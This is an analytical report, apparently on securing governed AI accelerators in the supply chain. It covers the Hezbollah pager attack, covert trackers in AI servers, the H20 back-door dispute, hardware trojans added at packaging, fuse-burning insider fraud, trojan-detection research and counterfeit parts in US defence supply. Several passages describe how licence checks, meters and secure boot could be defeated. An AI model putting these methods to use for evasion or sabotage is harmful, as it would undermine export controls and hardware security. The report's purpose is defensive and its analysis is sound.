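An interceptor has to open somebody else's product and close it again without leaving a trace, while a state that controls the manufacturing can design the product around the alteration. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group and political party, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the operation.

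The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Budapest firm had made them under licence. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that this firm was an Israeli front. Hezbollah was therefore buying a working product with a plausible brand and supplier.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport scanners to see whether they set off an alarm, and they didn't. The explosive was a thin sheet between the two cells of the battery pack, and the detonator had none of the usual metal parts. Some users noticed that the batteries ran down quickly, but nobody seems to have treated this as a security problem. The battery also stored less energy than normal for its weight, because part of the weight was explosive. Measuring the capacity or taking a battery apart would have been more likely to reveal the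 explosive than scanning the pagers.

Comparing the pagers with each other would not have revealed the alteration, because they all had it. A signed list of components would also have matched the altered pagers, since the attacker controlled the company that would have signed it. For an accelerator, the equivalent is a manufacturer or packaging plant that adds a circuit to every unit, perhaps inside the chip package, where a photograph of the board can't show it. The buyer then needs to know independently what the product should contain, or to measure something that the alteration necessarily changes, such as power use.

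The operation was also expensive, because Israel had to create a supplier and a product and then persuade the right customer to buy it. A state might go to that much trouble to reach a military enemy or a major AI laboratory, but targeting the general market for accelerators this way would make little sense.

### Trackers in AI servers and the H20 dispute

US authorities have reportedly used interdiction to enforce the rules on AI chips. In August 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. They chose shipments they thought might be diverted to China. Most of the trackers were in the packaging. In one 2024 case, officials had put large trackers on the shipping boxes and hidden smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

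A tracker needs no change to the accelerator and, unlike a location check based on signed replies, works while the server is switched off. But it reports only its own location, so it becomes useless once somebody throws away the box, finds the device or moves the accelerators to another server. Its battery will also eventually run out. Smugglers already know to look for trackers. Resellers told Reuters that they checked shipments for them, and in a US criminal case from that month, one defendant had been warned to search a server carefully for one. Trackers therefore suit investigations of particular shipments better than long-term monitoring of a data centre.

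China raised a similar concern on 31 July 2025, when its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, Nvidia's accelerator for the Chinese market. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have tracking functions, as the Chip Security Act had proposed that May. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such a function.

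Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also ruled out kill switches. He argued that a permanent control built into a chip would be a gift to hackers, and distinguished it from software that a customer chooses to install. Nvidia's voluntary location tool falls into the second category, but a mandatory compute licence would not. A chip that stops when a regulator declines to issue a new licence has a kill switch in the ordinary sense, even if the regulator publishes exactly how the switch works.

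The dispute is hard to settle with evidence, because Nvidia can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors lacks a hidden function. China could test H20s and look for unexplained traffic, but a clean result would have the same limits as Apple's. Both sides also had motives unrelated to the hardware, since China wanted to encourage its own chip makers and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there.

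### Two parties who each suspect an implant

A buyer in a restricted country and a foreign regulator can disagree about which part of a server is the implant. The regulator regards a tracker or licensing module as a legitimate control, and an interposer that stops it from working as tampering. The buyer may see the module as foreign spying equipment and the interposer as protection. If the regulator adds its hardware secretly during shipping, as US authorities reportedly did, the buyer cannot distinguish a tracker from an NSA beacon without taking the hardware apart.

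Fear of espionage can make tamper seals less useful as a control. A buyer who fears espionage will open the case, X-ray the boards and perhaps remove anything unexplained. If the regulator then finds a chip's tamper seal broken, it can't tell whether the buyer was looking for a back door or fitting an interposer. If the regulator punishes every broken seal, the buyer must either accept unknown hardware or look guilty.

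A published design would reduce the problem. The regulator could put the same module in every unit, disclose its circuits and let the buyer destructively test a few samples. The module could also be limited to signing short location replies, and the buyer could see each message that leaves the building. But publication would make the module easier to find and remove, so it would have to be secure even against someone who knew how it worked. A hidden tracker can be much cruder because it depends mainly on not being found.

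Publishing the design also wouldn't show whether the delivered unit matches it. The buyer and the regulator could choose samples together from a finished shipment, so that neither could prepare the units in advance. They would still need a test that finds small changes, because two people can look directly at an altered product and see nothing wrong, as happened with the pagers.

### What interdiction offers a chip's owner

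Interdiction gives an attacker temporary access to a device that belongs to someone else. The owner of a governed chip gains almost nothing from it, because they already have permanent access and have no need to make the box look unopened.

The method is more useful to a reseller. A company in a third country could receive accelerators, have technicians disable the licence check, and ship them to a customer who has paid for unlocked chips. The NSA's newsletter describes the same sequence of opening, altering and repackaging, but here the final buyer would be willing. One workshop could serve many buyers, who would not need the technical skill themselves.

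Intelligence agencies would have other reasons to intercept AI servers. An implant in a network card or BMC might let them copy a company's models or disrupt its training runs. An agency might also want to disable a governed chip's security functions without the owner's knowledge, perhaps to make later access easier. A regulator that found the alteration could then wrongly accuse the owner.

Dishonest owners could exploit that uncertainty by blaming the shipper for changes they made themselves. To prevent this, the regulator needs a record of the equipment's condition when the owner takes responsibility for it. The owner and an independent inspector could photograph the boards, check the seals and collect signed attestations from every part that can produce them, and the owner would be free to reject the shipment. After that inspection, the owner could no longer blame the shipper for a newly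 broken seal or an obvious extra component, although any alteration the inspection missed would still lead to a dispute.

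## Hardware trojans added in packaging and assembly

An inspector who photographs a server's boards on delivery may spot an extra component but can't see inside the accelerator's package. Someone who adds a circuit before the packaging plant seals the package can therefore hide it from the buyer, the regulator and perhaps the chip's designer.

A hardware trojan's trigger, the condition that activates it, might be a rare input or a certain number of days in use. The trojan's payload might leak a key or make a licence check succeed. A trojan without a trigger is active from the start, so routine tests are more likely to expose it.

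A dishonest foundry can put a trojan in the die itself. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) lists three ways to do this, which are adding, swapping or removing components. To add components, the attacker has to find empty space in a crowded layout and run wires to a signal that matters. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) took a little over an hour to put trojans into the finished design of a chip with four encryption circuits. In every manufactured sample, the trojans leaked the encryption keys through small changes in power use.

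A packaging plant receives finished dies, so an attacker there can't easily change a die's circuits. An added part can reach only what passes into or out of the die. On an accelerator, that includes power, the clock signal, firmware loaded from flash memory and all traffic to and from main memory.

### From finished dies to a module

In outline, the production of a current accelerator goes like this:

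1. The foundry makes the compute dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory stacks, each of which stands on a base die with some logic of its own.
2. A packaging plant bonds the compute dies and memory stacks to an interposer, whose fine wires connect them. The joints are tiny solder balls called microbumps.
3. The plant mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections out far enough for ordinary soldering.
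4. Test machines check the package and burn any fuses still left to set.
5. A contract manufacturer, such as Foxconn or Wistron, solders the package and its supporting parts to a module board.

TSMC's version of steps 2 and 3 is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), and its main CoWoS plants are in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers have factories in several countries, so a regulator would need to know the route of each batch, not just of each product.

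### Where an added part could defeat the rules

| Place | What the attacker would gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between the accelerator and its flash memory | Old or altered firmware, or a restored licence record | Researchers have done this on server and laptop boards |
| On the power supply | A voltage glitch at every start | Commercial implants have done this on a games console |
| On a power sensor or reference clock | A meter that undercounts | Argument only |
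| On the links between dies | Copied or altered memory contents | Researchers have modelled this on multi-die processors |
| At the machine that burns the fuses | A chip without its restrictions, or two chips with one identity | Argument only |

There appears to be no public demonstration of any of these on a data-centre accelerator.

The easiest place to hide a circuit may be inside the flash chip's package, which is much simpler than the accelerator's. A flash chip with a second die inside could look the same and carry the same markings. Like Hudson's implant, the second die couldn't make a chip run altered code if that chip checks the copy it runs, but it might still restore old licence records.

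Some meters would be easier to defeat than others. A counter on the die that tracks the compute clock's cycles is fairly safe, because slowing the clock also slows the work. A licence that lasts for a fixed time is more vulnerable if the chip measures time with a clock on the board. Running that clock at half speed would make a 30-day licence last 60 days, but the attacker would gain nothing if the compute circuits took their speed from the same clock.

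Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator from outside by measuring its power use. If someone at the board factory added a path that carried a third of the current around the sensor, the reading would be a third too low. A regulator could check for this by running a standard job and comparing the reading with those from other modules, but this wouldn't work if every module from that factory had the same extra path.

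### Fraud at the fuse-burning machine

An insider at the fuse-burning machine could compromise a chip without adding a circuit, by setting the machine to skip the fuse that makes a licence compulsory or the one that closes off the factory test functions. The chip would still pass every test of speed and memory. Its attestation could reveal the missing fuse, but only if the owner requested an attestation.

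Designers can make this fraud harder by treating a blank fuse as the strictest setting, so that a chip doesn't compute until someone has set it up fully. The manufacturer can also check the fuses on a second machine run by different staff.

Issuing an identity twice would leave two working chips where the regulator's records show one. This is easy to do if the machine generates each secret key and writes it into the chip. It is much harder if the chip generates its own key and releases only the public half, because the machine never has the secret key to copy.

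An insider could still record a good chip as scrap and sell it without registering it. Suppose a plant tests 100,000 packages and rejects 5,000. If an insider also diverts 200 good ones, the rejection rate rises from 5% to 5.2%, which could easily pass for normal variation. To prevent this, someone independent would have to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed. An unregistered chip would escape location checks, but it would still need a licence if its fuses were set correctly.

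### An altered high-security USB drive

Some of the best experimental evidence of a trojan added after manufacture comes from *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), in which Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues altered a Kingston DataTraveler 5000 USB drive. The drive had a US government security certification (FIPS 140-2, level 2) and a steel case filled with epoxy resin. The resin came off more easily than the researchers had expected.

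Inside the drive, a processor handled the password and an FPGA encrypted the data. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits depend on a configuration file that it loads at every start. The drive stored this file unencrypted in a separate flash chip, next to the processor's firmware.

The researchers changed the file so that the encryption method, AES-256, no longer carried out its substitution step. That step is what makes AES hard to reverse without the key. Without it, the encryption of a 16-byte block *p* reduces to

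E(p) = L(p) ⊕ K,

where *L* is a fixed rearrangement that anyone can undo, *K* is a constant that depends on the key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Someone who knows one block and its encrypted form can calculate

K = E(p) ⊕ L(p)

and then decrypt any other block that uses the same *K*. The drive divided its storage into 512-byte sectors of 32 blocks, and each position in a sector had its own constant. The attacker therefore needed 32 known blocks from one sector to read everything on the drive.

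The altered firmware recorded those 32 blocks while the owner used the drive, so the attacker only had to get the drive back later. The owner would have noticed nothing, because the drive worked normally and the encrypted data still looked random. The researchers estimate that a prepared attacker could carry out the attack in about a day, although working out the design took far longer.

The drive tested its firmware and encryption at every start, but the tests were part of the firmware in the same flash chip, and the researchers switched them off. The board also held a separate security chip, which Swierczynski and colleagues recommend using for the tests. Encrypting the configuration file would have helped less, since earlier researchers had recovered the keys for such files in under a day by measuring FPGAs' power use.

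Swierczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware trojan in an FPGA is a "corner case", because the attacker changes a file and not the silicon, and that a simpler change to the processor's firmware could have stored the key or turned off encryption on this drive. The attack would not work on an accelerator's compute die, because its circuits are fixed. But it would seriously threaten a governed chip whose licence meter or external root of trust was an FPGA that accepted unsigned configuration files.

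### Trojans and guards inside a multi-die package

Research on trojans in multi-die packages has mostly used models of general-purpose processors. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022) describes attacks on a design with 64 cores on eight dies. Each core keeps its own copies of data from memory, and the cores exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. The system that handles these messages doesn't check whether a core has permission to use the data.

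A trojan on one die can change data belonging to a core on another. It watches for messages about a chosen address, claims sole ownership of the data there, intercepts the replies and writes a false value to memory. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) describes a way to steal data instead. A spy program on one die encodes the data in a series of permitted requests, and a trojan on another die reads them.

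An accelerator's memory stacks only answer requests, so a trojan in a stack's base die would have to act through its responses. It could, for example, return false data when the compute die read a particular address. If the governing firmware kept its code or licence records in that memory without checking them, the false data might be enough to defeat the firmware. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) notes that work on the security of multi-die packages still consists mainly of threat analysis and proposed defences.

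One proposed defence uses an "active" interposer, which contains circuits as well as the usual wires. All messages between dies cross the interposer, so its circuits can check each request against a list of what the sending die may access and block any request that isn't allowed. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) review several such designs, most of them their own, in *2.5D Root of Trust*. In a 64-core design, checking the messages that keep copies of data consistent reduced performance by about 4% on average.

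Active interposers can be made with old manufacturing technology, such as 65 or 90 nm, so Williams and colleagues think a trusted domestic factory could realistically produce them. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) makes the same suggestion. It adds that one die could not impersonate another, because the interposer would contain the circuits that connect each die to the network.

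An active interposer might also be a good place for a licence meter, since it could count all the data that the compute dies exchange with memory. But whoever assembles the package could replace the interposer with one that has no guard or meter. To prevent this, the compute die would need to authenticate the interposer and stop working if the check failed. That would require pairing keys inside the package, with the same repair problems described earlier.

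### Finding changed circuits with a microscope

The study most often used to judge whether inspectors could find a trojan, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), examined dies, not packages. It compared four real chips with their design files. One team made ten small changes to each chip's design files, and the other looked for the differences without knowing where they were. The researchers changed the files because they couldn't alter finished chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

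The searchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed its lowest layers with an electron microscope, and had software compare every cell (a small block of logic) with the design:

| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
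| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

They found 37 of the 40 changes, which is impressive given that the changes affected about one cell in 85,000. But the chips were tiny. The area examined on the 28 nm chip was 0.962 mm², while an H100's compute die measures 814 mm². At the same speed, one microscope would need

814 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 30,500 hours ≈ 3.5 years.

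A laboratory could use several microscopes, or faster ones designed for chips. But the H100's transistors are much smaller than those on the 28 nm chip, so they would need sharper images.

Better images may not be enough to detect trojans. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the photographs and found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same from the back of the chip. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs. In most of the lookalike pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

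They then designed a trojan for a small processor by swapping two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. The trojan gave every program full access to the processor, including its secrets. They simulated these chips but did not manufacture them. Designers can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells, with little effect on size or speed, but they must do this before the foundry makes the chip.

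### X-rays and electrical tests of packages

X-rays can show the inside of a package without destroying it. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator in a CoWoS package. Even at a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the scan could not show the fine wiring in the interposer beneath the microbumps.

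Inspection on a production line has to be faster, and its images are less sharp. Yahyaei and colleagues, who were looking for manufacturing defects rather than trojans, simulated such a system with a resolution of about 7 micrometres. By their rule, a feature should be two to three times larger than the resolution to show reliably, which here means at least 14 to 21 micrometres. An extra die with its own solder joints should be detectable at that resolution, but a rerouted wire or a replacement die with the same outline and joints would not be.

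An electrical test may reveal changes that X-rays miss. In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) used one die to check its neighbours through their shared power supply. The die varies its own power use at chosen frequencies and measures how the voltage responds. Adding a circuit elsewhere in the package changes that response slightly, even while the circuit is idle, so the test doesn't need to activate the trojan.

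Monfared and colleagues tried this on an AMD FPGA with three programmable dies. The test distinguished a design with 129 connections across the interposer from one with 133, and it detected a trojan in an encryption circuit on the next die. But they emulated all the tampering by reprogramming the chip, without opening a package or fitting a new part. They also did not show that a trojan's effect is larger than the normal differences between two packages of the same model.

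### The need for a trusted reference

All these methods compare a chip with something the inspector trusts. Puschner and colleagues had the design files because Moos had designed the chips. For an accelerator, an inspector would need the designs of the compute dies, interposer, memory base dies and substrate, and those designs belong to several companies.

The electrical test uses earlier measurements as its reference. If the packaging plant adds a circuit before anyone takes those measurements, the reference will include the trojan. The test is therefore better at detecting changes made after a trusted measurement, for example during shipping or repair. To find a trojan from the packaging plant, a laboratory could measure a few packages and then take them apart to confirm that they match the design.

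Taking a package apart usually destroys it. The hardware engineer Bunnie Huang, quoted in Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation* (2019), compares hardware inspection with software, where a computer can check a file's signature each time it uses the file. The equivalent for hardware would be to inspect every transistor and wire, which would probably leave nothing usable. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that detailed forensic methods take days to weeks per device, so laboratories examine only small samples.

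Testing a sample reveals little about the other units if the attacker altered only a few. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry might put a trojan in only part of a batch, though it would have to pay for extra masks. A packaging plant wouldn't have this expense, because it assembles each package separately and could alter a single one. The regulator should therefore pick its own samples from the finished batch.

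### Whether packaging trojans cost too much to matter

The parts for a hidden circuit may not be very expensive, although designing and fitting one seems like a lot of effort when an owner could attack the firmware instead. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats Huang's estimates of tens of thousands of dollars for an implant connected by fine wires inside a package, and hundreds of thousands for one in a package about the size of the die. Counterfeiters already have many of the skills, which lowers the cost. If development cost $500,000 and the implant went into 10,000 accelerators, that would be $50 per accelerator, plus the cost of making and fitting each implant.

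These estimates probably don't cover an implant in a CoWoS package, where space is tight, heat is a problem and a mistake ruins very expensive parts. They also leave out the cost of getting access. The attacker would need the help of several people at the plant, or of the company itself, which could lose its largest customers if anyone found out. A single data-centre owner is unlikely to manage this, but a government with power over the plant might. Israel had similar control over the company that supplied Hezbollah's pagers.

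Such a government could alter every unit the line makes so that a secret trigger unlocks it. Most of the accelerators would go to customers unaware of the change, and their chips would operate within the rules and pass routine tests. A buyer who knew the trigger could buy a chip from any dealer and unlock it, without needing a workshop or a corrupt reseller. A compromised line is therefore more dangerous than the cost of one implant suggests, but the trojan is also easier to discover, because any unit that a laboratory takes apart would contain it.

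An attacker who only wants a few thousand unlocked chips would find it cheaper to bribe the operator of the fuse-burning machine than to add a trojan during packaging, and the bribe would leave no extra part to find. Manufacturers should probably secure that machine before paying for microscopes to look for added parts. They can also limit what an added circuit could do by keeping the licence check, its records and its clock on the compute die, and by authenticating everything that comes from outside the die. The attacker would then need to glitch the die or get a trojan into it.

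## Counterfeit parts in US defence supply

Nobody has publicly shown that a packaging plant added a trojan to an accelerator, but the US military has repeatedly installed chips that were not what the seller had described. Most of the sellers seem to have wanted money, and passed off old chips as new. Their trade shows how a part with a false history can be resold many times undetected, and how hard it is for even a very large buyer to keep such parts out.

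### What counts as counterfeit

The US Department of Defense treats a part as counterfeit if it is an unauthorised copy or substitute that someone has misrepresented as coming from its authorised source. The definition appears in GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A chip can therefore be counterfeit even if the company named on it really made it. Engineers commonly distinguish seven kinds:

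| Kind | What the buyer really gets |
|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part from old equipment, sold as new |
| Re-marked | A part with a false label, such as a later date or a higher speed |
| Overproduced | An extra unit that a contract factory made and sold without permission |
| Defective | A unit that failed the manufacturer's tests |
| Cloned | Another maker's copy of the design |
| Tampered | A part with a deliberate change, such as a hardware trojan |
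| Falsely documented | A part with forged certificates, test results or shipping records |

The kinds overlap because recycled parts are usually re-marked too. Senator Carl Levin described the process at a November 2011 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). Electronic waste goes to Chinese cities such as Shantou, where workers take the boards apart by hand and sometimes wash the chips in a dirty river. They may then sand off the old markings, recoat the surface to hide the scratches, and print new ones.

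Demand for these parts arises because weapons stay in service much longer than chips stay in production. When the military needs a spare for a 10- or 20-year-old system, the original manufacturer may have stopped making it, and Levin said there may be little choice but to buy on the open market. Once authorised sellers run out, the remaining stock is held by brokers and independent distributors, who often can't trace a part back to its factory. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys about 90% of the military's repair parts, supports more than 2,400 weapon systems.

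### The Senate inquiry of 2011 and 2012

The committee's staff asked large defence contractors and some of their testing companies about suspected counterfeits found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases involving about a million parts. Stars and Stripes (2012) reported that the parts came from more than 650 suppliers. The staff then traced about 100 cases back through the supply chain. More than 70% led to China, and most of the rest led to known resale points for Chinese parts in Britain and Canada. Because the staff chose which cases to trace, the 70% figure is only a rough guide to where counterfeits came from.

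One of the traced parts was a transistor in the night-vision and targeting system of the Navy's SH-60B helicopter:

1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold the transistors to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts in April 2008.
4. Thomson sent them to a recycler, Technology Conservation Group (TCG), as scrap, in a 72-pound batch of surplus stock.
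5. TCG, which also distributes parts, thought the packaging looked original and sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010.
6. Texas Spectrum put them into filters for Raytheon, which built the filters into the night-vision units.

Two other customers rejected parts from the same lot, and a laboratory working for one of them told TCG that the parts looked counterfeit. TCG didn't warn Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem from the Senate staff, after one of the units had gone to a ship in the Pacific. Each company knew its own supplier, but nobody had traced the whole supply chain.

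In another case, the contractor L-3 noticed a problem only because the failure rate of a memory chip in its cockpit displays rose from 8.5% to 27%. By then, it had installed chips from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays. Counterfeits that work normally don't give this warning. The chip maker Xilinx told the committee that recycled parts may work at first, but that it may be "next to impossible" to predict how much longer they will last.

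### GAO's undercover purchases

GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators tested the market for military-grade parts by buying from it. They invented a company, including employees and a website, and applied to join three online platforms that sell such parts. Two accepted the company, and none of the three contacted its references.

The investigators made 16 purchases: seven of obsolete or rare parts, five of real part numbers with a date later than the last production run, and four of part numbers that had never existed. They chose among the cheapest offers and bought from the first seller who gave enough information to complete the purchase. All 16 orders went to sellers in China. SMT Corp., a private testing laboratory, examined the 12 purchases with real part numbers and judged every one suspect counterfeit.

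No honest seller could have filled nine of the 16 orders, because no genuine part matched the request. Only the seven obsolete or rare parts could have been genuine, and GAO bought those from the cheapest sellers. This makes the result less damning, and GAO warned that its sample couldn't show how common counterfeits were. The result does show that a careless buyer could easily get a counterfeit, and 40 sellers offered to supply parts that had never existed.

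The laboratory's results also show which tests worked:

| Test | Purchases that failed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 |
| Electron microscope images of the surface | 10 |
| Opening the package to examine the die | 9 |
| Chemical composition | 6 |
| X-ray of the inside | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 1 |
| Soldering | 1 |

Visual inspection caught all 12, so the sellers probably didn't expect a careful buyer. Three of the purchases passed when the laboratory opened the chip package, which suggests that the chips were the right type but the sellers had misrepresented their age or condition. A Raytheon executive told the Senate committee that counterfeiters adapt when buyers develop new tests, so visual inspection may be less effective today than it was in 2012.

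### Section 818 and the procurement rules

Congress acted before either investigation had finished. Section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012, which became law on 31 December 2011, required the Department of Defense to define counterfeit electronic parts and to make its larger contractors detect, avoid and report them. It also made contractors pay for mistakes, after taxpayers had just paid nearly $2.7 million to fix missile computers that contained suspect memory chips.

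Under the rules GAO described in 2016, a contractor could charge the government for replacing a counterfeit part only if the government had supplied the part, the contractor had an approved detection system, and the contractor had reported the problem within 60 days. The Department of Defense's *DFARS Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Electronic Parts Final Rule* requires contractors to pass the detection requirements down to every tier of subcontractor that supplies electronic parts.

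A standard contract clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets the order in which contractors may look for a part:

1. They must first try the original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or sellers that buy only from those two.
2. If the part is out of production and none of those has it in stock, they may use a supplier they have vetted themselves, but they take responsibility for the part being authentic.
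3. If that fails too, they may buy elsewhere, but must promptly tell the government and inspect, test and authenticate the part.

A contractor that can't trace a part back to its manufacturer must also test it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the standards for this work. AS5553, which the department adopted in 2009, is for companies that build whole systems, and AS6081 is for distributors. Both treat buying from an authorised source as the best protection and testing as a fallback. The department also accredits some chip suppliers, as a later section explains.

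### Why the incident counts don't measure prevalence

Contractors and agencies report suspect parts to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database. GIDEP received only 271 reports for 2009 and 2010, the years in which the Senate staff found 1,800 cases, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Reporting later became mandatory, but GAO counted only 526 reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Most came in the first two years, when Congress was paying attention and contractors were searching their old stock.

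Some of the later fall in reports may reflect fewer counterfeits, because contractors had become stricter about their suppliers. But the Defense Logistics Agency, despite buying most of the military's spares, filed nine reports in five years. The Army and Air Force filed none and left reporting to their contractors. GAO also found 268 reports of suspect counterfeits in a separate Navy-run database, and could confirm that only ten of them had reached GIDEP.

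ERAI, a private company that lets its sources stay anonymous, received more than 4,000 reports over roughly the same period. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, which has ERAI's latest figures, counts 748 suspect or substandard parts, down 29.1% from 1,055 in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. Most of the drop is because the 2024 total included a batch of 248 parts that the US government reported that May. Without that batch, the drop is about 7%. Obsolete parts made up 60% of the 2025 total, but 36% were still in production, so demand for discontinued parts explains only some of the trade.

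None of these figures gives the share of parts that are counterfeit. A part enters the count only if somebody tests it, recognises the problem and reports it, and the published totals don't include the number of parts that passed. A report can cover one chip or thousands, and the Senate's cases averaged more than 500 parts each.

### How many parts a buyer has to test

Random sampling can give a better answer for a particular lot. The formula for auditing Supermicro's boards, (1 − f)^n, applies here too, with *f* as the counterfeit share of the lot and *n* as the number of parts tested. For a 95% chance of finding at least one counterfeit when 1% of the parts are counterfeit, the buyer needs

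n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.

This assumes a large lot and a perfect test. A small lot needs slightly fewer samples, about 258 if it has 1,000 parts and ten counterfeits. That is still a quarter of the lot, and the buyer can't use a chip after opening its package.

Real tests miss some counterfeits. Of the suspect counterfeits that ERAI recorded in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, which is two passes for every failure. (The rest had no electrical result on record.) The true ratio could be higher or lower. Companies often leave successful results out of their reports, but ERAI doesn't classify a part as counterfeit just because it failed an electrical test. If a test catches a fraction *d* of the counterfeits, *f* in the formula becomes *f × d*, and the number of samples rises quickly:

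| Counterfeit share of the lot | Perfect test | Test that catches half | Test that catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 58 | 88 |
| 1% | 298 | 598 | 897 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 5,990 | 8,986 |

As with trojans, the buyer also has to choose the samples, or a dishonest seller could put the good parts in the top tray.

Accelerators are easier to check for counterfeits because a buyer can request a signed attestation from every unit without opening it. This would expose a consumer graphics card with a data-centre label, but not a worn-out H100 sold as new, because the attestation covers the chip's identity and firmware rather than its years of use.

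### The fake Cisco switches

Counterfeiters have also found ways around the authenticity checks built into products. In autumn 2019, an IT company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software update. It learned that they were probably counterfeit and called in the security firm F-Secure, which wanted to know whether they contained a back door. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) compares two of the counterfeits, which had different designs, with a genuine Catalyst 2960-X switch.

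In a genuine Cisco switch, the start-up code checks that the software comes from Cisco, and the software then checks that the hardware does too. The counterfeiters wanted to run Cisco's real software, so they had to stop it from rejecting their hardware. On the first fake, the stored software was identical to Cisco's file. A small circuit on the underside of the board changed some of the start-up code as the processor loaded it, exploiting a timing flaw in the processor's read-only code. The altered start-up code then changed Cisco's software in memory, after the signature check but before the software ran.

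This is close to what Hudson demonstrated on a Supermicro board in 2018, but here somebody had put it into products for sale. It also got past secure boot without the voltage glitches described earlier.

The makers of the second fake had redesigned the circuit board to include the modification. They replaced a memory chip with another component and removed its markings with a laser. Janushkevich concludes that they either had Cisco's design files or put a lot of work into copying the board.

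F-Secure found no back door in either switch, though it had only "reasonable" confidence in that finding, and two units can't represent every fake on the market. All the changes it identified served to bypass the authenticity checks. But a later intruder could more easily install something permanent on a switch with weakened start-up checks.

The fakes had visible flaws, such as port numbers in the wrong shade and a missing holographic sticker, but the company didn't notice them until the update. Going back to the old software didn't fix the switch, so the update had probably overwritten some of the counterfeiters' changes. A manufacturer of governed chips might catch modified boards in the same way, by changing what its firmware checks from one release to the next, but an owner who knows that a board is modified would avoid the update.

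### The Aksoy case

Onur Aksoy of Miami sold counterfeit Cisco equipment on a much larger scale. He ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay, which imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong and took in more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). The Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies and Entities Charged in Scheme to Traffic* (2022) estimated the equipment's retail value at over $1 billion, but prosecutors later put it at hundreds of millions of dollars.

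Most of the devices were older, cheaper Cisco models, some used or discarded, which counterfeiters in China had altered to pass as newer ones. They often added pirated software and extra components, some of which bypassed Cisco's checks that the hardware was authentic and the software licence paid for. A compute licence on an accelerator would have a different purpose, but criminals had already found it profitable to add hardware that defeats a licence check. The 1,156 devices that agents seized from Aksoy's warehouse in 2021 had a retail value of just over $7 million, or about $6,000 each. A data-centre accelerator costs several times as much, so a counterfeiter could afford to spend more on each one.

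The equipment reached hospitals, schools and the military. Investigators found it in classified information systems and in platforms that support the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the B-52 bomber and other aircraft. In at least two cases, these platforms were flight simulators. Many of the devices failed or malfunctioned, but the prosecutors don't mention spying in their account.

Customs officers seized about 180 shipments to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent seven letters telling him to stop. He answered at least two of the letters with forged documents, sent through his lawyer. His suppliers split the shipments into smaller parcels, and he used false delivery addresses in Ohio. He could evidently earn more from the shipments that got through than he lost to seizures. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to six and a half years in May 2024.

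### Which of these frauds would work with AI chips

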